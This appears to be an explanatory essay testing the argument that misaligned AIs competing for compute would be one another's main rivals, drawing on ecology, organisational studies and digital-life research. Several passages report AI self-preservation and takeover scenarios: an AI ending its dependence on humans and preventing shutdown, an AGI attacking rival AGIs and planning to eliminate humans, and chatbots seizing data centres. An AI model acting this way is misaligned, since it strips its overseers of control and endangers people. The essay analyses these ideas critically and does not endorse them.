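# Competition for compute and whether it would make AIs one another's main rivals

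## What is the argument that AIs would be one another's main rivals?

AI systems need specialised chips, electricity to run them, and training data, and companies already compete for all three. AI safety researchers also ask what would happen if AI systems came to pursue their own goals and competed for these resources themselves. One answer, borrowed from ecology, is that an AI's main rivals would be other AIs, because they need the same things, while humans, who live on food, water and land, would matter less as rivals. The usual reply is that humans own the chips and the power stations.

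### The ecology

An ecological niche is the set of conditions and resources a population needs to persist, such as a range of temperatures, a kind of food or a place to breed. Two populations' niches overlap to the degree that they draw on the same resources. According to the competitive exclusion principle, two populations cannot coexist indefinitely if the same single resource limits both of them in the same way. One population will be at least slightly better at living on the resource, and it will grow until too little is left to sustain the other, which dies out. *The Limits to AIs* (Ugo Bardi, 2026) retells the standard illustration, a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled organism Paramecium into one flask with one food supply, and one species went extinct.

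One population can drive out another by using a shared resource only if a shortage of that resource limits both populations. Lions and antelopes breathe the same air, but air never runs short for either, so neither can drive the other out by breathing.

The principle does not depend on hostility either. Ecologists call competition exploitative when one party harms another only by using up what it needs, and call it interference when one harms the other directly, by attacking it or shutting it out. Exploitative competition alone can lead to exclusion. Bardi gives the example of bacteria, which have no purposes but still displace one another, because the lineages whose chemistry happens to persist are the ones that remain.

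### Compute, and why an AI would acquire more of it

Compute is the processing capacity, meaning chips and the power to run them, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts the billions of numerical settings inside a model until its outputs are what its developers want. Running the finished model also takes compute, and each additional copy uses more of it. Compute therefore limits both how capable developers can make an AI and how many copies of it can run at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade in which larger models, larger datasets and more computation during use steadily improved AI systems. It adds that an AI, unlike a lone human, can make as many copies of itself as its compute allows.

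*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model that measures the AI population in compute. Its unit is the "AI instance", a fixed quantity of compute sufficient to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger system counts as several instances. Under this convention, a shortage of chips limits the number of AIs much as a shortage of grass limits the number of antelopes.

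The argument concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that acts on goals its developers did not intend. The term implies no malice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars might affect AI safety, uses it for any system whose objectives fail to reflect the constraints humans intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may specify the goal badly and leave a loophole, as legislators do when a law permits what they meant to forbid. Or a system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing, but different behaviour once people use it.

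An AI may have reason to acquire compute even if its goal has nothing to do with computers. If one AI's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to raise a shop's sales, more chips would let the first search through more proofs and the second run more copies of itself to try out more prices. Neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. Compute and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, and the literature calls such aims instrumental goals. Bengio and colleagues include self-preservation, control over one's environment and self-improvement among them.

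The argument about rivalry is mostly about later and more capable systems than today's. *Why AIs aren't power-seeking yet*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, considers both the capability and the inclination of present systems. It judges that the AIs of the time were mostly not effective enough for pursuing resources such as compute to be a good strategy. It also says that they sometimes pursued objectives of their own, and it expects more of this as capabilities grow.

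### The argument in premises

Set out in full, it runs as follows.

1. AI systems all live on the same limited resources, namely chips, electricity and data.
2. Rivalry is fiercest between parties that live on the same limited resource.
3. Humans live on other things, such as food, water and farmland.
4. The party that competes hardest with an AI for what it lives on is the party that threatens it most.
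5. Therefore AIs threaten one another more than humans threaten them.

The argument takes only one claim from ecology, that rivalry is fiercest between users of the same resource. This claim is looser than competitive exclusion, the principle used to support it. Competitive exclusion concerns which populations can coexist in the long run, and it does not determine who an individual's main rivals are. It applies to populations whose members reproduce and pass on their traits while sharing a scarce resource, so anyone who applies it to AIs has to show that AI systems form such populations.

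What AIs and humans live on is a matter of fact, and it can change. Humans do not eat electricity, but they heat homes and run hospitals with it, and data centres stand on land that could be farmed. Bengio and colleagues reject the separation outright. They write that a predator and its prey occupy different niches, whereas AI systems are "explicitly designed to occupy ours", since developers build them to do things that humans have traditionally done. They prefer the comparison with an invasive species that outcompetes a native one. This slightly shifts the meaning of "niche" from what a population consumes to the work it does. The two are connected, because most humans pay for their food by working, but an AI could take over a person's job without using anything that the person eats. The premise about separate niches therefore looks much weaker if niches are understood as occupations than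 if they are understood as diets.

The fourth premise is that the greatest danger to an agent comes from whoever competes with it most, so an agent that plans ahead should guard against that competitor. This premise is easy to skip. Ecology cannot supply it, because organisms such as paramecia do not plan. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, even if all the claims about chips and farmland are true.

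The argument also assumes that AIs have interests of their own at stake. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) distinguishes two cases. If AI agents serve the people who deploy them, then when two agents compete for the same job opening or concert ticket, the contest is between their users, and calling the agents rivals is only shorthand. If the agents are "survival-driven", humans and AIs become two species competing for finite resources, including computational resources, economic opportunities and decision-making authority. So even where the paper grants AIs interests of their own, it does not grant that humans and AIs depend on different resources.

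### Competitors and holders

The reply that humans hold the chips and the power bears on the strategic premise, because someone can control what others depend on without competing with them for it. In Gause's experiment, two species of Paramecium competed for food in a flask. Gause had no use for the food, so by the measure of niche overlap he was not their rival, but he could have killed both species by pouring the flask down the sink.

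A competitor for a resource needs it for itself and leaves less for others, while a holder decides who gets it. Humans currently hold nearly everything an AI runs on: companies own the data centres, utilities supply the electricity, and engineers choose which model runs on which machines. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes how humans may restore AI instances after a failure, or reward them in normal times with data, hardware or capital. Humans can also withhold all of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. Humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI anticipates that humans may try to shut it down. This gives an AI a reason to guard against humans that is unrelated to what either consumes.

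AIs differ from the paramecia in Gause's flask in a way that supports the reply. A paramecium could not know that Gause existed, but a capable AI could know a great deal about the people who run its data centre and plan around them. Bengio and colleagues reason that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation might find it rational to end its dependence on humans and then prevent them from ever disabling it. An AI with no interest in farmland could reach that conclusion just as easily.

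The same party can both compete for compute and hold it. A company that rents out chips, and also wants them back to train its next model, competes with its tenants and controls their supply. An AI that gained command of a data centre would also become a holder, controlling compute that other AIs depend on. The reply therefore describes an arrangement that could change, while the argument from niches is supposed to rest on something more lasting. One can consistently accept that other AIs would be an AI's closest competitors and that humans are, for now, the holders it has most reason to worry about. The remaining disagreement is over which of these relations makes someone a main threat, and for how long.

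### Who has argued what

Different texts make different parts of the argument. An essay by a writer who signs as A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, comes closest to its conclusion. It is about war between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that would match humans across most intellectual tasks. The author expects an AGI to attack other AGIs before it attacks humans, because an early campaign against humans would spend resources on "a lesser threat" and leave the attacker exposed to more intelligent opponents. The author also argues that destroying a rival AGI would take fewer resources, since a cyberattack and strikes on a few sites might be enough, while exterminating humans would take a campaign across the whole planet.

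The essay argues from capability, on the grounds that a cleverer opponent is more dangerous. It never presents chips or power as what the AIs are fighting over, so it makes the claim about shared niches at most implicitly, by assuming that similar systems get in each other's way. It also undercuts its own ranking of other AIs as a greater threat than humans. Because humans can always build another AGI, A. Nobody at one point calls them "the real security risk" and has the AGI prepare from the start to eliminate them. A. Nobody admits that all this is speculation and offers no cases, only signs to look out for, such as advanced AI projects that fail for no visible reason.

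Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind current AI, makes the argument about resources more directly. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he imagines two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one grabs more data centres to make itself smarter, the two begin to compete, and the more competitive one wins. The magazine Noema reports the same idea as a survival-of-the-fittest culling among superintelligences. Hinton doesn't use the concept of a niche or rank humans as a lesser threat, and he expects humans to be "left in the dust". His version is a useful check on the argument because, in it, humans could lose everything to the winning AI without being any AI's main rival.

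The self-published simulation study *Godlike Causal Eventuality* explicitly applies competitive exclusion to rival AIs. One agent took complete control in every trial at every level of random noise the author tried, though with enough noise the initial leader won only 47 per cent of the time. That result depends on the growth rules the author chose. The author also gives the usual exception, that agents can coexist if they live on separate resources, which the argument about AIs and humans assumes they would.

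Bardi explicitly states the ecological principle but applies it to competition between AIs and humans. His essay, which he wrote with the AI model Claude, treats AIs as a single species whose demand for solar power would compete with farming for land until most AIs moved into space, leaving AIs and humans in separate niches. He does not forecast rivalry between AIs, but his premises include it, because he describes models as varying replicators, where those that perform well are copied and the rest are discarded. Humans do the selecting, at least for now, so his account also includes a holder, although he does not draw the distinction.

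Hintze (2026), a specialist in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers, makes the most cautious statement of the argument. His paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tests whether language models can reproduce and evolve, and introduces the question with competitive exclusion. He declines to say whether AI competes with humans for one niche. In a closing note to AI readers, he asks them not to make themselves evolve, because replicators that evolve become a separate species, and a new species would compete for the resources the others depend on. "Whether yours would share a niche with ours, no one can say," he writes, though he thinks a contest over chips and energy has arguably started. He judges that lineages of language models competing with one another for compute and energy are "still far off".

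## When does sharing a niche drive one competitor out?

Gause's experiment with two species of Paramecium was one of a series, and in another experiment, another pair of species continued to coexist. Comparing the pairs shows what must be true for one population to drive out another.

### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause describes growing two species of Paramecium in small glass tubes, each holding five cubic centimetres of dilute salt solution. Their only food was a bacterium that could not multiply in the solution, so he controlled exactly how much there was. He replaced the liquid and the bacteria every day. Some tubes started with 20 Paramecium caudatum, some with 20 of the smaller Paramecium aurelia, and some with 20 of each. Every day he also removed a tenth of the contents, counted the cells in it and threw them away.

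On its own, each species grew to a ceiling and stayed near it. Gause measured the ceilings by total cell volume, because the species differ in size. In his clearest series, aurelia reached 105 units and caudatum 64. When he doubled the bacteria, the ceilings rose to 195 and 137, so food limited both species.

In the shared tubes, both species grew for five days, and at the start caudatum did slightly better than it did alone. By the fifth day there were about 65 units of aurelia and 25 of caudatum. A unit of caudatum ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of aurelia, so together the two populations ate the same amount as 106 units of aurelia, almost exactly what the food could support. From then on, neither could grow except at the other's expense. Gause's daily sampling removed a tenth of each population. Aurelia bred faster and regained more than it had lost, while caudatum declined until it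 died out. Whenever he repeated the experiment under these conditions, one species displaced the other entirely.

Aurelia was not the better competitor in every setting. Gause thought it succeeded partly because it resisted the waste products of the bacterium he used as food. When he and two colleagues left that bacterium out, caudatum multiplied faster. Which species did better then depended on whether quick feeding or resistance to waste mattered more.

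Gause found that P. aurelia and Paramecium bursaria could live together. His 1936 review, *The Principles of Biocoenology*, credits the finding to work he published in 1935, although popular accounts often include it in the 1934 experiment. He fed this pair a mixture of bacteria and yeast. P. aurelia was better at eating the bacteria suspended near the top of the tube, and P. bursaria was better at eating the yeast that settled on the bottom. Either species could live anywhere in the tube, but competition pushed each towards the zone where it fed best. If something disturbed their numbers, the mixture returned to the same balance, within limits. In Macmillan's textbook figure, *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, the species that survived beside P. bursaria is instead P. caudatum, which died out beside P. aurelia.

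Later work has complicated the part about yeast. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, fed eight yeasts to P. aurelia and found that it swallowed them but could not grow on them. They concluded that bacteria had contaminated Gause's yeast cultures. Their finding does not settle what P. bursaria was living on, but one candidate is the carbohydrates made by the green algae inside its cell. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes an experiment that paired P. bursaria with each of two other bacteria-eaters. The competitors coexisted when P. bursaria had its algae, but one species excluded the other when the researchers removed them. Gause's general explanation still holds, since P. bursaria could coexist with a competitor for bacteria as long as it had a second source of food.

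### Hardin's four words

Gause did not state a general law. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the American biologist Hardin (1960) traced the idea through several earlier writers and found it curious that ecologists had named it after Gause. Hardin stated the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." His version applies to populations that live in the same territory and do not interbreed, and even the slightest advantage in how fast one multiplies is enough for it to drive the other out. He added that no two things in the real world are exactly equal, so one population will always have an advantage.

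Hardin illustrates this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance. The confiscations leave the ratio between the two accounts unchanged, but the interest keeps shifting it towards the second depositor, who ends up with everything. Exclusion is certain in this model, but it is extremely slow when the competitors are nearly equal. Hardin does not work out how long it takes, but if the two start with equal balances and the bank pays interest once a year, the first depositor still has one per cent of the money after about 47,000 years.

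Hardin also argued that no experiment could refute the principle in isolation from other ideas. If two apparently identical species coexist in an experiment, a believer in the principle will conclude that they differ in some unnoticed way and look for the difference. Hardin admitted that this is circular and compared it to Newton's first law, which cannot be tested alone either, because no body in the universe is free of outside forces. On his view, scientists test a whole system of ideas that includes the principle. Critics objected at once. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a short reply in the journal Science, argued that there was little reason to believe the principle as usually formulated, and warned that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence.

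Hardin's defence makes the principle harder to apply to AI. If coexistence always proves that the niches differed, we can only conclude that two competitors share a niche after one of them has disappeared. To predict the outcome, we have to identify the limiting resource beforehand, as Gause did when he doubled the bacteria and saw the maximum populations of both species rise.

### The equations, and a worked example

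Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the mathematics of competition in the 1920s and early 1930s, and Gause used their equations. For two species with populations N₁ and N₂:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

The left-hand side is the rate at which a population is changing. r is how fast the species multiplies when it has all the room it needs, and K is its carrying capacity, the population the environment can support when the species lives alone. The competition coefficient α measures how much of species 1's room one member of species 2 takes up, compared with one member of species 1, and β measures the reverse. The bracket is the room left over. A population grows when its bracket is positive, stays constant when it is zero, and shrinks when it is negative.

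Suppose that K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 800 and both coefficients are 0.9. If a few members of species 2 arrive where species 1 is established at 1,000, the residents take up as much of species 2's room as 900 of its own members would. The environment can support only 800 of species 2, so the newcomers die out. If species 2 is instead established at 800, it takes up 720 of species 1's 1,000 places, which leaves 280 free, so newcomers of species 1 multiply. Because only species 1 can invade, it excludes species 2 whatever numbers they start from.

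With both coefficients at 0.5, either species can invade the other. The populations stop changing when both brackets are zero, so N₁ = 1,000 − 0.5N₂ and N₂ = 800 − 0.5N₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives N₁ = 600 + 0.25N₁, so N₁ is 800 and N₂ is 400. Together they number 1,200, more than either could reach alone, because each uses something the other leaves.

| Both coefficients | Room for newcomers of species 2 | Room for newcomers of species 1 | Outcome |
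|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 − 500 = 300 | 1,000 − 400 = 600 | Both persist, at 400 and 800 |
| 0.9 | 800 − 900 = −100 | 1,000 − 720 = 280 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.5 | 800 − 1,500 = −700 | 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 | Neither can invade, so the early numbers decide |

The general condition for coexistence is that α must be less than K₁/K₂ and β less than K₂/K₁. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, explains the ecologist Peter Chesson's more intuitive version: each species must limit itself more than it limits the other. In the example, one member of species 1 uses up a thousandth of its own species' room. With coefficients of 0.9, it uses up about one 889th of species 2's room, which is a larger share, so species 1 limits species 2 more than it limits itself. With coefficients of 0.5, it uses up one 1,600th of species 2's room, which is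 a smaller share.

Overlap alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. If both species had a carrying capacity of 1,000, they could coexist even with coefficients of 0.9, at about 526 each. But a population can lose out to one that barely shares its resources, if the other population is large enough. If species 1 could reach 10,000 and species 2 only 800, coefficients of just 0.1 would be enough for exclusion, because 10,000 members of species 1 would take up 1,000 of species 2's places, more than the 800 it has. This matters for the claim that humans and AIs live on different things, because a small overlap would protect humans only if AIs' demand stayed modest.

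### The species that can live on least

The coefficients describe how much one population depresses another, but not how it does so. The ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule based on the resource itself. Every species has a break-even level, usually written R* ("R star"), the lowest concentration of the resource at which its births still replace its losses. When several species compete for one limiting resource, the species with the lowest R* displaces the others.

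If two kinds of algae share a tank and both are limited by phosphorus, the one that can survive on less phosphorus will drive the other out. Suppose alga A breaks even at 2 units of phosphorus per litre and alga B at 3. While phosphorus is plentiful, both grow, and B may grow faster. As they multiply, they draw the concentration down. Below 3 units, B loses more cells than it produces, but A keeps multiplying until the concentration settles at 2, where B cannot survive. If there are two limiting resources, such as phosphorus and nitrogen, the species can coexist only if each has the lower break-even level on one of them. Many experiments with plankton have matched the predictions of Tilman's rule, although ecologists have tested it less often in other groups.

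Gause's figures also fit the rule. He removed a tenth of each population every day, so each had to grow by about a tenth a day to stay level. With ample room, aurelia grew at a rate of 1.12 a day and caudatum at 0.79. Dividing 0.1 by each rate gives a rough estimate of the share of the food that had to remain free for each species to break even, about 9 per cent for aurelia and 13 per cent for caudatum. Once aurelia had eaten the free share down towards 9 per cent, caudatum could no longer make up for the cells Gause removed. Gause identified this daily removal as the main influence on the pace of replacement in his tubes.

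Under Tilman's rule, the species that can sustain its population at the lowest level of the shared resource wins. It need not be the largest, the best fighter or the fastest-growing when the resource is plentiful.

### Why so many species coexist

A single lake or patch of sea can contain dozens of species of drifting algae, though competitive exclusion alone should leave very few. The water is well mixed, the species need much the same light and minerals, and the minerals run short in summer, so competition ought to be severe. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson posed this problem, which ecologists call the paradox of the plankton. He attributed the diversity mainly to changing conditions. If conditions change about as quickly as one species can exclude another, the advantage passes to a different species before the first has eliminated its competitors.

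Stevenson tested this answer in a computer simulation. Foragers moved over a grid of 2,500 cells, ate a resource that grew back, and died if they could not meet their needs. The two species differed only in how readily they bred. When otherwise able to reproduce, slow breeders had a 1-in-80 chance of doing so in each generation, and fast breeders had a 1-in-10 chance. In a constant environment, ten invading fast breeders drove a resident population of slow breeders to extinction in all ten runs, after 654 generations on average. When Stevenson lowered the invaders' chance of breeding to 1 in 15, extinction took 1,223 generations. When he added summers and winters, the two species could sometimes persist together, because the slow breeders carried reserves into the winter and the fast breeders recovered quickly afterwards. They coexisted only in narrow ranges of season length and breeding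 rate.

The mathematics also allows more coexistence than the slogan suggests. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources that regenerate in a particular way. They showed that the earlier proofs limiting the number of species to the number of resources all relied on the restrictive assumption that growth rates change linearly with resource levels.

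Ecologists also tried to calculate how similar two species can be and still coexist, an idea called limiting similarity. The usual model arranges resources along a line, such as seeds from small to large, gives each species a bell-shaped curve of the sizes it eats, and calculates how far apart the peaks must be for both to survive. The idea has lost favour because real species differ in many ways at once and the model has produced few testable predictions.

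Exclusion is hard to demonstrate outside the laboratory, too. *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure* reviewed three reputed cases from the field: a group of parasitic wasps, a group of flatworms, and red and grey squirrels. It judged that competition was an unlikely explanation in all three and that earlier writers had overlooked alternatives. Exclusion may still happen in nature, but the clearest evidence for it comes from glass tubes and sealed jars, where experimenters kept the conditions uniform.

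### Do close relatives compete hardest?

Charles Darwin argued that competition is usually most severe between closely related species because they resemble one another in habits and structure. The same reasoning suggests that AIs would be one another's main rivals because they are alike. In one of the passages that Hardin collected from the *Origin of Species*, Darwin says that each new variety will "press hardest on its nearest kindred". His examples include a small Asiatic cockroach that drove out a larger relative in Russia, and imported hive-bees that were displacing a stingless native bee in Australia.

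His reasoning assumes that relatives need the same things. Gause's experiments show how this assumption can fail. He tested three species of the genus Paramecium, and P. aurelia excluded one of the others but coexisted with the third. P. aurelia and P. caudatum also each completely displaced Stylonychia pustulata, a single-celled organism from a different genus. Hardin recounts that the ornithologist David Lack at first dismissed differences in beak size among Galápagos finches as unimportant to diet. Lack changed his mind after reading Gause, because three closely related species of ground finch were living in the same habitat and something had to be keeping them from competing. In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) used evidence from Arctic plants to argue that the harsh physical environment there often overrides competition, so that related species with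 extremely similar requirements frequently grow side by side.

Two later studies tested Darwin's claim and reached different answers. In 2008 James Cahill and colleagues pooled five experiments on competition between plants, covering 142 species, and found that relatedness was at best a weak guide to how strongly plants suppressed one another. In 2011 Cyrille Violle and colleagues kept pairs of bacteria-eating protist species (single-celled organisms such as Paramecium) together in the laboratory for many generations. Closer relatives excluded one another more often and more quickly, and where both survived, the weaker one's numbers fell more. Closer relatives also tended to have mouths of similar size, which affects what they can eat, but relatedness predicted coexistence better than mouth size did.

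A likely reason for the difference is that almost all plants compete for light, water and a few minerals, so a distant relative can shade a plant just as effectively as a close one. Protists in a jar differ mainly in which bacteria they can catch, and they inherit the equipment for that. Shared descent therefore makes competition fiercer when relatives share needs that others do not have. Two AI models from one lineage, meaning a model family or training recipe that passes on its traits, would be close relatives. But every large model needs chips, so by this reasoning an unrelated model could compete for them just as hard.

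### Losing out and being attacked

So far this section has covered which populations persist, but the argument about AIs also needs its premise about danger. P. caudatum died out because P. aurelia ate bacteria that it needed, and no P. aurelia attacked it. This is purely exploitative competition. Hardin makes a related point when he denies that the principle implies that nature must always be "red in tooth and claw".

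Gause distinguished indirect struggle, in which species compete for food, from direct struggle, in which one species lives by destroying another. His examples of direct struggle were the fox and the hare, and the tuberculosis bacillus and the human it infects. The species in these pairs do not compete for food. Gause studied direct struggle with Didinium nasutum, a single-celled predator that needs a fresh Paramecium every three hours. He put five P. caudatum in a tube and added three Didinium two days later. The predators multiplied, ate every Paramecium and then starved. Didinium was the deadliest species that P. caudatum met in Gause's laboratory, but it did not eat bacteria, as P. caudatum did, so by the measure of niche overlap it was hardly a competitor.

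Even Didinium had no hostile intent. It does not hunt for particular prey, and simply seizes whatever touches its mouthparts.

Interference competition falls between these cases, and the direct harm it involves need not be an attack. Gause grew two species of yeast together in sugary liquid, where the alcohol they produced stopped their growth before the sugar ran out. One species produced about 2.2 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as the other. In a shared tube, each unit of that species held back the other about three times as much as a unit of the other species held back its own growth. Gause suspected that other waste products added to the effect. Such poisoning can push a competition coefficient above 1, and if both coefficients are high enough, whichever population gets established first keeps the other out (the last row of the table).

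Animals also kill their competitors. In 1989 Gary Polis, Christopher Myers and Robert Holt reviewed intraguild predation, in which one species kills and eats another that uses similar resources. The killer gains a meal and loses a competitor. This is the closest ecology comes to supporting the claim that the competitor for one's food is also the one to fear. But the danger still depends on facts that niche overlap does not measure, chiefly whether the competitor can kill and whether killing is worth the risk and effort. A species can also wipe out another without competing for its food or preying on it, as humans have done to many species by turning their habitat into farmland.

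## Does the principle hold for firms and computer programs?

The competitive exclusion principle does not require the competitors to be alive, as Hardin's savings accounts show. It applies only if a population grows on a resource that runs short, its members leave copies in proportion to how much of the resource they get, and the copies inherit whatever made their parents good or bad at getting it. Without inheritance, a population that got most of the resource today would have no advantage tomorrow.

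Competitive exclusion can occur without either population evolving. P. aurelia displaced P. caudatum within weeks because it was already the better competitor under Gause's conditions. Exclusion requires one lasting difference between two populations, not the steady supply of new differences that evolution requires.

### Day-care centres and chip makers

Organisational ecologists are sociologists who study firms of one type much as biologists study a population of animals. *Structure, Affect and Identity as Bases of Organizational Competition and Cooperation* (Ingram and Yue, 2008) describes how they borrowed the Lotka–Volterra equations from biology to detect competition. If two types of organisation depend on the same customers or workers, an increase in the number of one type should reduce the other's foundings, slow its growth or increase its failures. In Israel, for example, villages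 of cooperating family farms, called moshavim, held back the communal farms called kibbutzim.

This method treats every organisation of a type as an equal competitor. Baum and Singh (1994), in *Organizational Niches and the Dynamics of Organizational Founding*, instead measured the overlap between individual organisations. They studied day-care centres in Toronto, whose licences state which ages of children they may enrol, and treated that age range as a centre's niche. They measured how crowded a niche was by counting all the centres, weighting each one by how far its ages overlapped with that niche.

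Suppose someone is considering opening a centre for two- and three-year-olds in a city that already has 40 centres. Ten of them take exactly those ages, ten take three- and four-year-olds, and 20 take only older children. The first ten count in full, the next ten count as half each, and the last 20 don't count, so the overlap density is 15. The non-overlap density is the remaining 25.

Baum and Singh found that high overlap density lowered the rate at which entrepreneurs founded new centres, while high non-overlap density raised it. Both effects appeared for nearby centres and for more distant ones. Baum and Singh explain the second effect by arguing that centres serving other ages do not take a newcomer's customers, and help it by increasing demand and making day care more socially accepted. The Lotka–Volterra equations would represent this as a negative competition coefficient, meaning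 that each additional member of one population makes room for more of the other.

Semiconductor companies have no licences of this kind, so *Networks, Knowledge, and Niches* (Podolny, Stuart and Hannan, 1996) used patents instead. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, and two companies whose patents cite the same inventions are probably working on the same technology. A company's niche was more crowded the more its citations overlapped with those of other companies. In data on the worldwide industry from 1984 to 1991, crowding reduced a company's life chances. Status, roughly the reputation a company earns by making inventions that others build on, improved those chances, especially in uncrowded niches.

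Both studies support the idea that sharing a niche hurts firms, but neither shows exclusion, since a lower founding rate or poorer prospects can persist for decades without any type of firm disappearing. Firms also fit the second condition poorly. New day-care centres come from entrepreneurs, not from existing centres dividing when they have plenty of customers. Because entrepreneurs look at the existing centres before deciding where to open, crowding can keep newcomers out of a niche before anything runs short. A firm in trouble can also change its niche, for instance by getting a licence for younger children, whereas a paramecium cannot change the mouth it inherited.

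Large and small firms in one industry often divide the market between them. In Ingram and Yue's main example, mass-market brewers make beer for the most common tastes, where large-scale production gives them an advantage. As these brewers came to dominate the industry, the number of small breweries also rose, because the big firms left customers with unusual tastes to the small ones. Researchers have found the same pattern among newspapers, wineries and car makers.

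Firms in crowded niches also cooperate more. Stuart (1998), in *Network Positions and Propensities to Collaborate*, followed semiconductor firms over six years and found that the most prestigious firms and those in crowded areas of technology formed alliances at the highest rates. Memory chips and microprocessors were crowded areas in the 1980s, while few firms worked on gallium arsenide chips. Stuart gives several reasons why close competitors would ally. They understand each other's technology, they waste money on duplicate research, and an alliance gives them an opportunity to collude. Ingram and Yue report that hotel managers in Sydney sent guests to their friends' hotels when their own were full and used social pressure to discourage price cuts. We can therefore use niche overlap to identify the parties whose actions affect one another most, but not to predict whether they will fight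 or cooperate. This is a problem for the premise that an AI's closest competitor is also its greatest threat.

### Programs that live on processor time

Computer programs can meet both conditions if somebody builds an environment in which they copy themselves. Adami's *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* traces the idea to Core War, a game in which players write programs that try to take over a computer's memory. The best strategy was to write a program that copied itself. In 1989 Steen Rasmussen put such programs into a simulated computer to see whether they would evolve, but they kept overwriting their neighbours as they copied themselves, and the populations soon died out.

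Avida, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology began building in 1993, avoids this by giving each program its own space on a grid. Each program receives a basic allowance of processor time in proportion to its length, so that long programs can copy themselves as quickly as short ones. A program gets extra time by reading numbers from its environment and performing logical operations on them, such as determining whether two inputs are both true. Copying occasionally introduces errors, which accumulate, and programs that get more time reproduce faster. Experiments usually start with an ancestor of 20 instructions that can only copy itself. Its descendants evolve to be several hundred instructions long and to perform a good fraction of the 78 rewarded operations.

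In the original version, the numbers never ran out, and every program lived in the same niche. Adami proposed linking each operation to a resource that programs would deplete by performing it. If two regions each contained the resource for a different operation, he expected each region to evolve specialists that could not invade the other. If performing one operation produced the resource for the next, he expected either a single type of program that could perform every operation or a colony of programs living on one another's products.

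In 2004 Stephanie Chow and colleagues, including Adami, reported an experiment along these lines in *Science*. They supplied a mixture of resources evenly across the grid, so the programs could not retreat to separate regions. A single ancestral type still split into specialists that persisted side by side. When too many programs performed one operation, they used up its resource, and programs with a rarer ability gained more. The number of coexisting types was highest at intermediate levels of supply and fell when resources were very scarce or very plentiful.

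All these programs needed processor time and had no substitute for it, yet they coexisted because they earned it in different ways and each program earned less as its type became more common. The argument about AIs starts from the fact that they all run on chips, but Avida shows that this isn't enough to put them in a single niche. An AI that earns its compute by translating documents could likewise coexist with one that earns it by designing drugs, provided that demand for each service is limited.

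Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, reports a similar result with machine-learning programs that made predictions from six sets of real data, including weather records and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions switched between several regimes, such as rising and falling markets, and only the best-performing program learned from each round. Li measured specialisation on a scale from 0 (no preferred regime) to 1 (devoted to a single regime). The average was 0.75 when programs received a bonus for winning in their preferred regime and stayed above 0.30 without the bonus, compared with about 0.13 for random behaviour.

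The preprint presents this as evidence that competition alone produces diversity, which is a strong reading. Li built the winner-take-all rule into the algorithm, so a program that won in one regime became more confident in the method it had used there, which would have helped it win there again. Li argues that softer competition would let programs spread themselves across regimes. No program died or reproduced, so the experiment shows how competitors can divide up a market, but not which populations would survive. Li also argues that programs need several regimes to specialise in different things, because in a single regime they would all adapt to the same conditions.

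In Core War, programs have only one objective and compete for one memory. *Digital Red Queen*, from the Japanese research company Sakana AI, describes an experiment in which language models wrote and improved Core War programs over many rounds of competition. The successive programs became more general, and programs with different code came to behave in similar ways, which Sakana AI calls convergent evolution. Competition had the opposite effect in Avida, where programs had several ways to earn processor time and became more different from one another.

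### Malicious programs on a shared machine

Malicious programs have competed on real computers as well. In 2003 the Welchia worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, entered Windows computers through the same flaw as an earlier worm, Blaster. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair, which would have kept out other worms that used the flaw. Welchia also generated enough traffic to disrupt networks. A year later, the Netsky worm removed two rivals, Mydoom and Bagle, from the computers it infected. The programmers who wrote Netsky and Bagle insulted each other in messages hidden in their code.

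Programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency come closer to competing for compute. They earn money for their operators in proportion to the processor time they take, so two of them on one server split the income. In 2019 the security firm Intezer reported that software from a criminal operation it called Pacha Group removed the mining programs of another, Rocke Group, from cloud servers. This is interference competition, since the software attacked its competitor directly. The servers stayed on because the operators could not earn money from a server that was switched off.

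These cases seem to only partly support the argument that AIs would be one another's main rivals. The programs attacked other programs and depended on the human owner, who bought the machine and paid for the electricity. But the owner could also remove all of them, and the criminals planned for that. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in 2019 that Rocke Group's software uninstalled the security products on the servers it infected. So Rocke Group had to deal with both a competitor for processor time and the owner's defences on the same machine.

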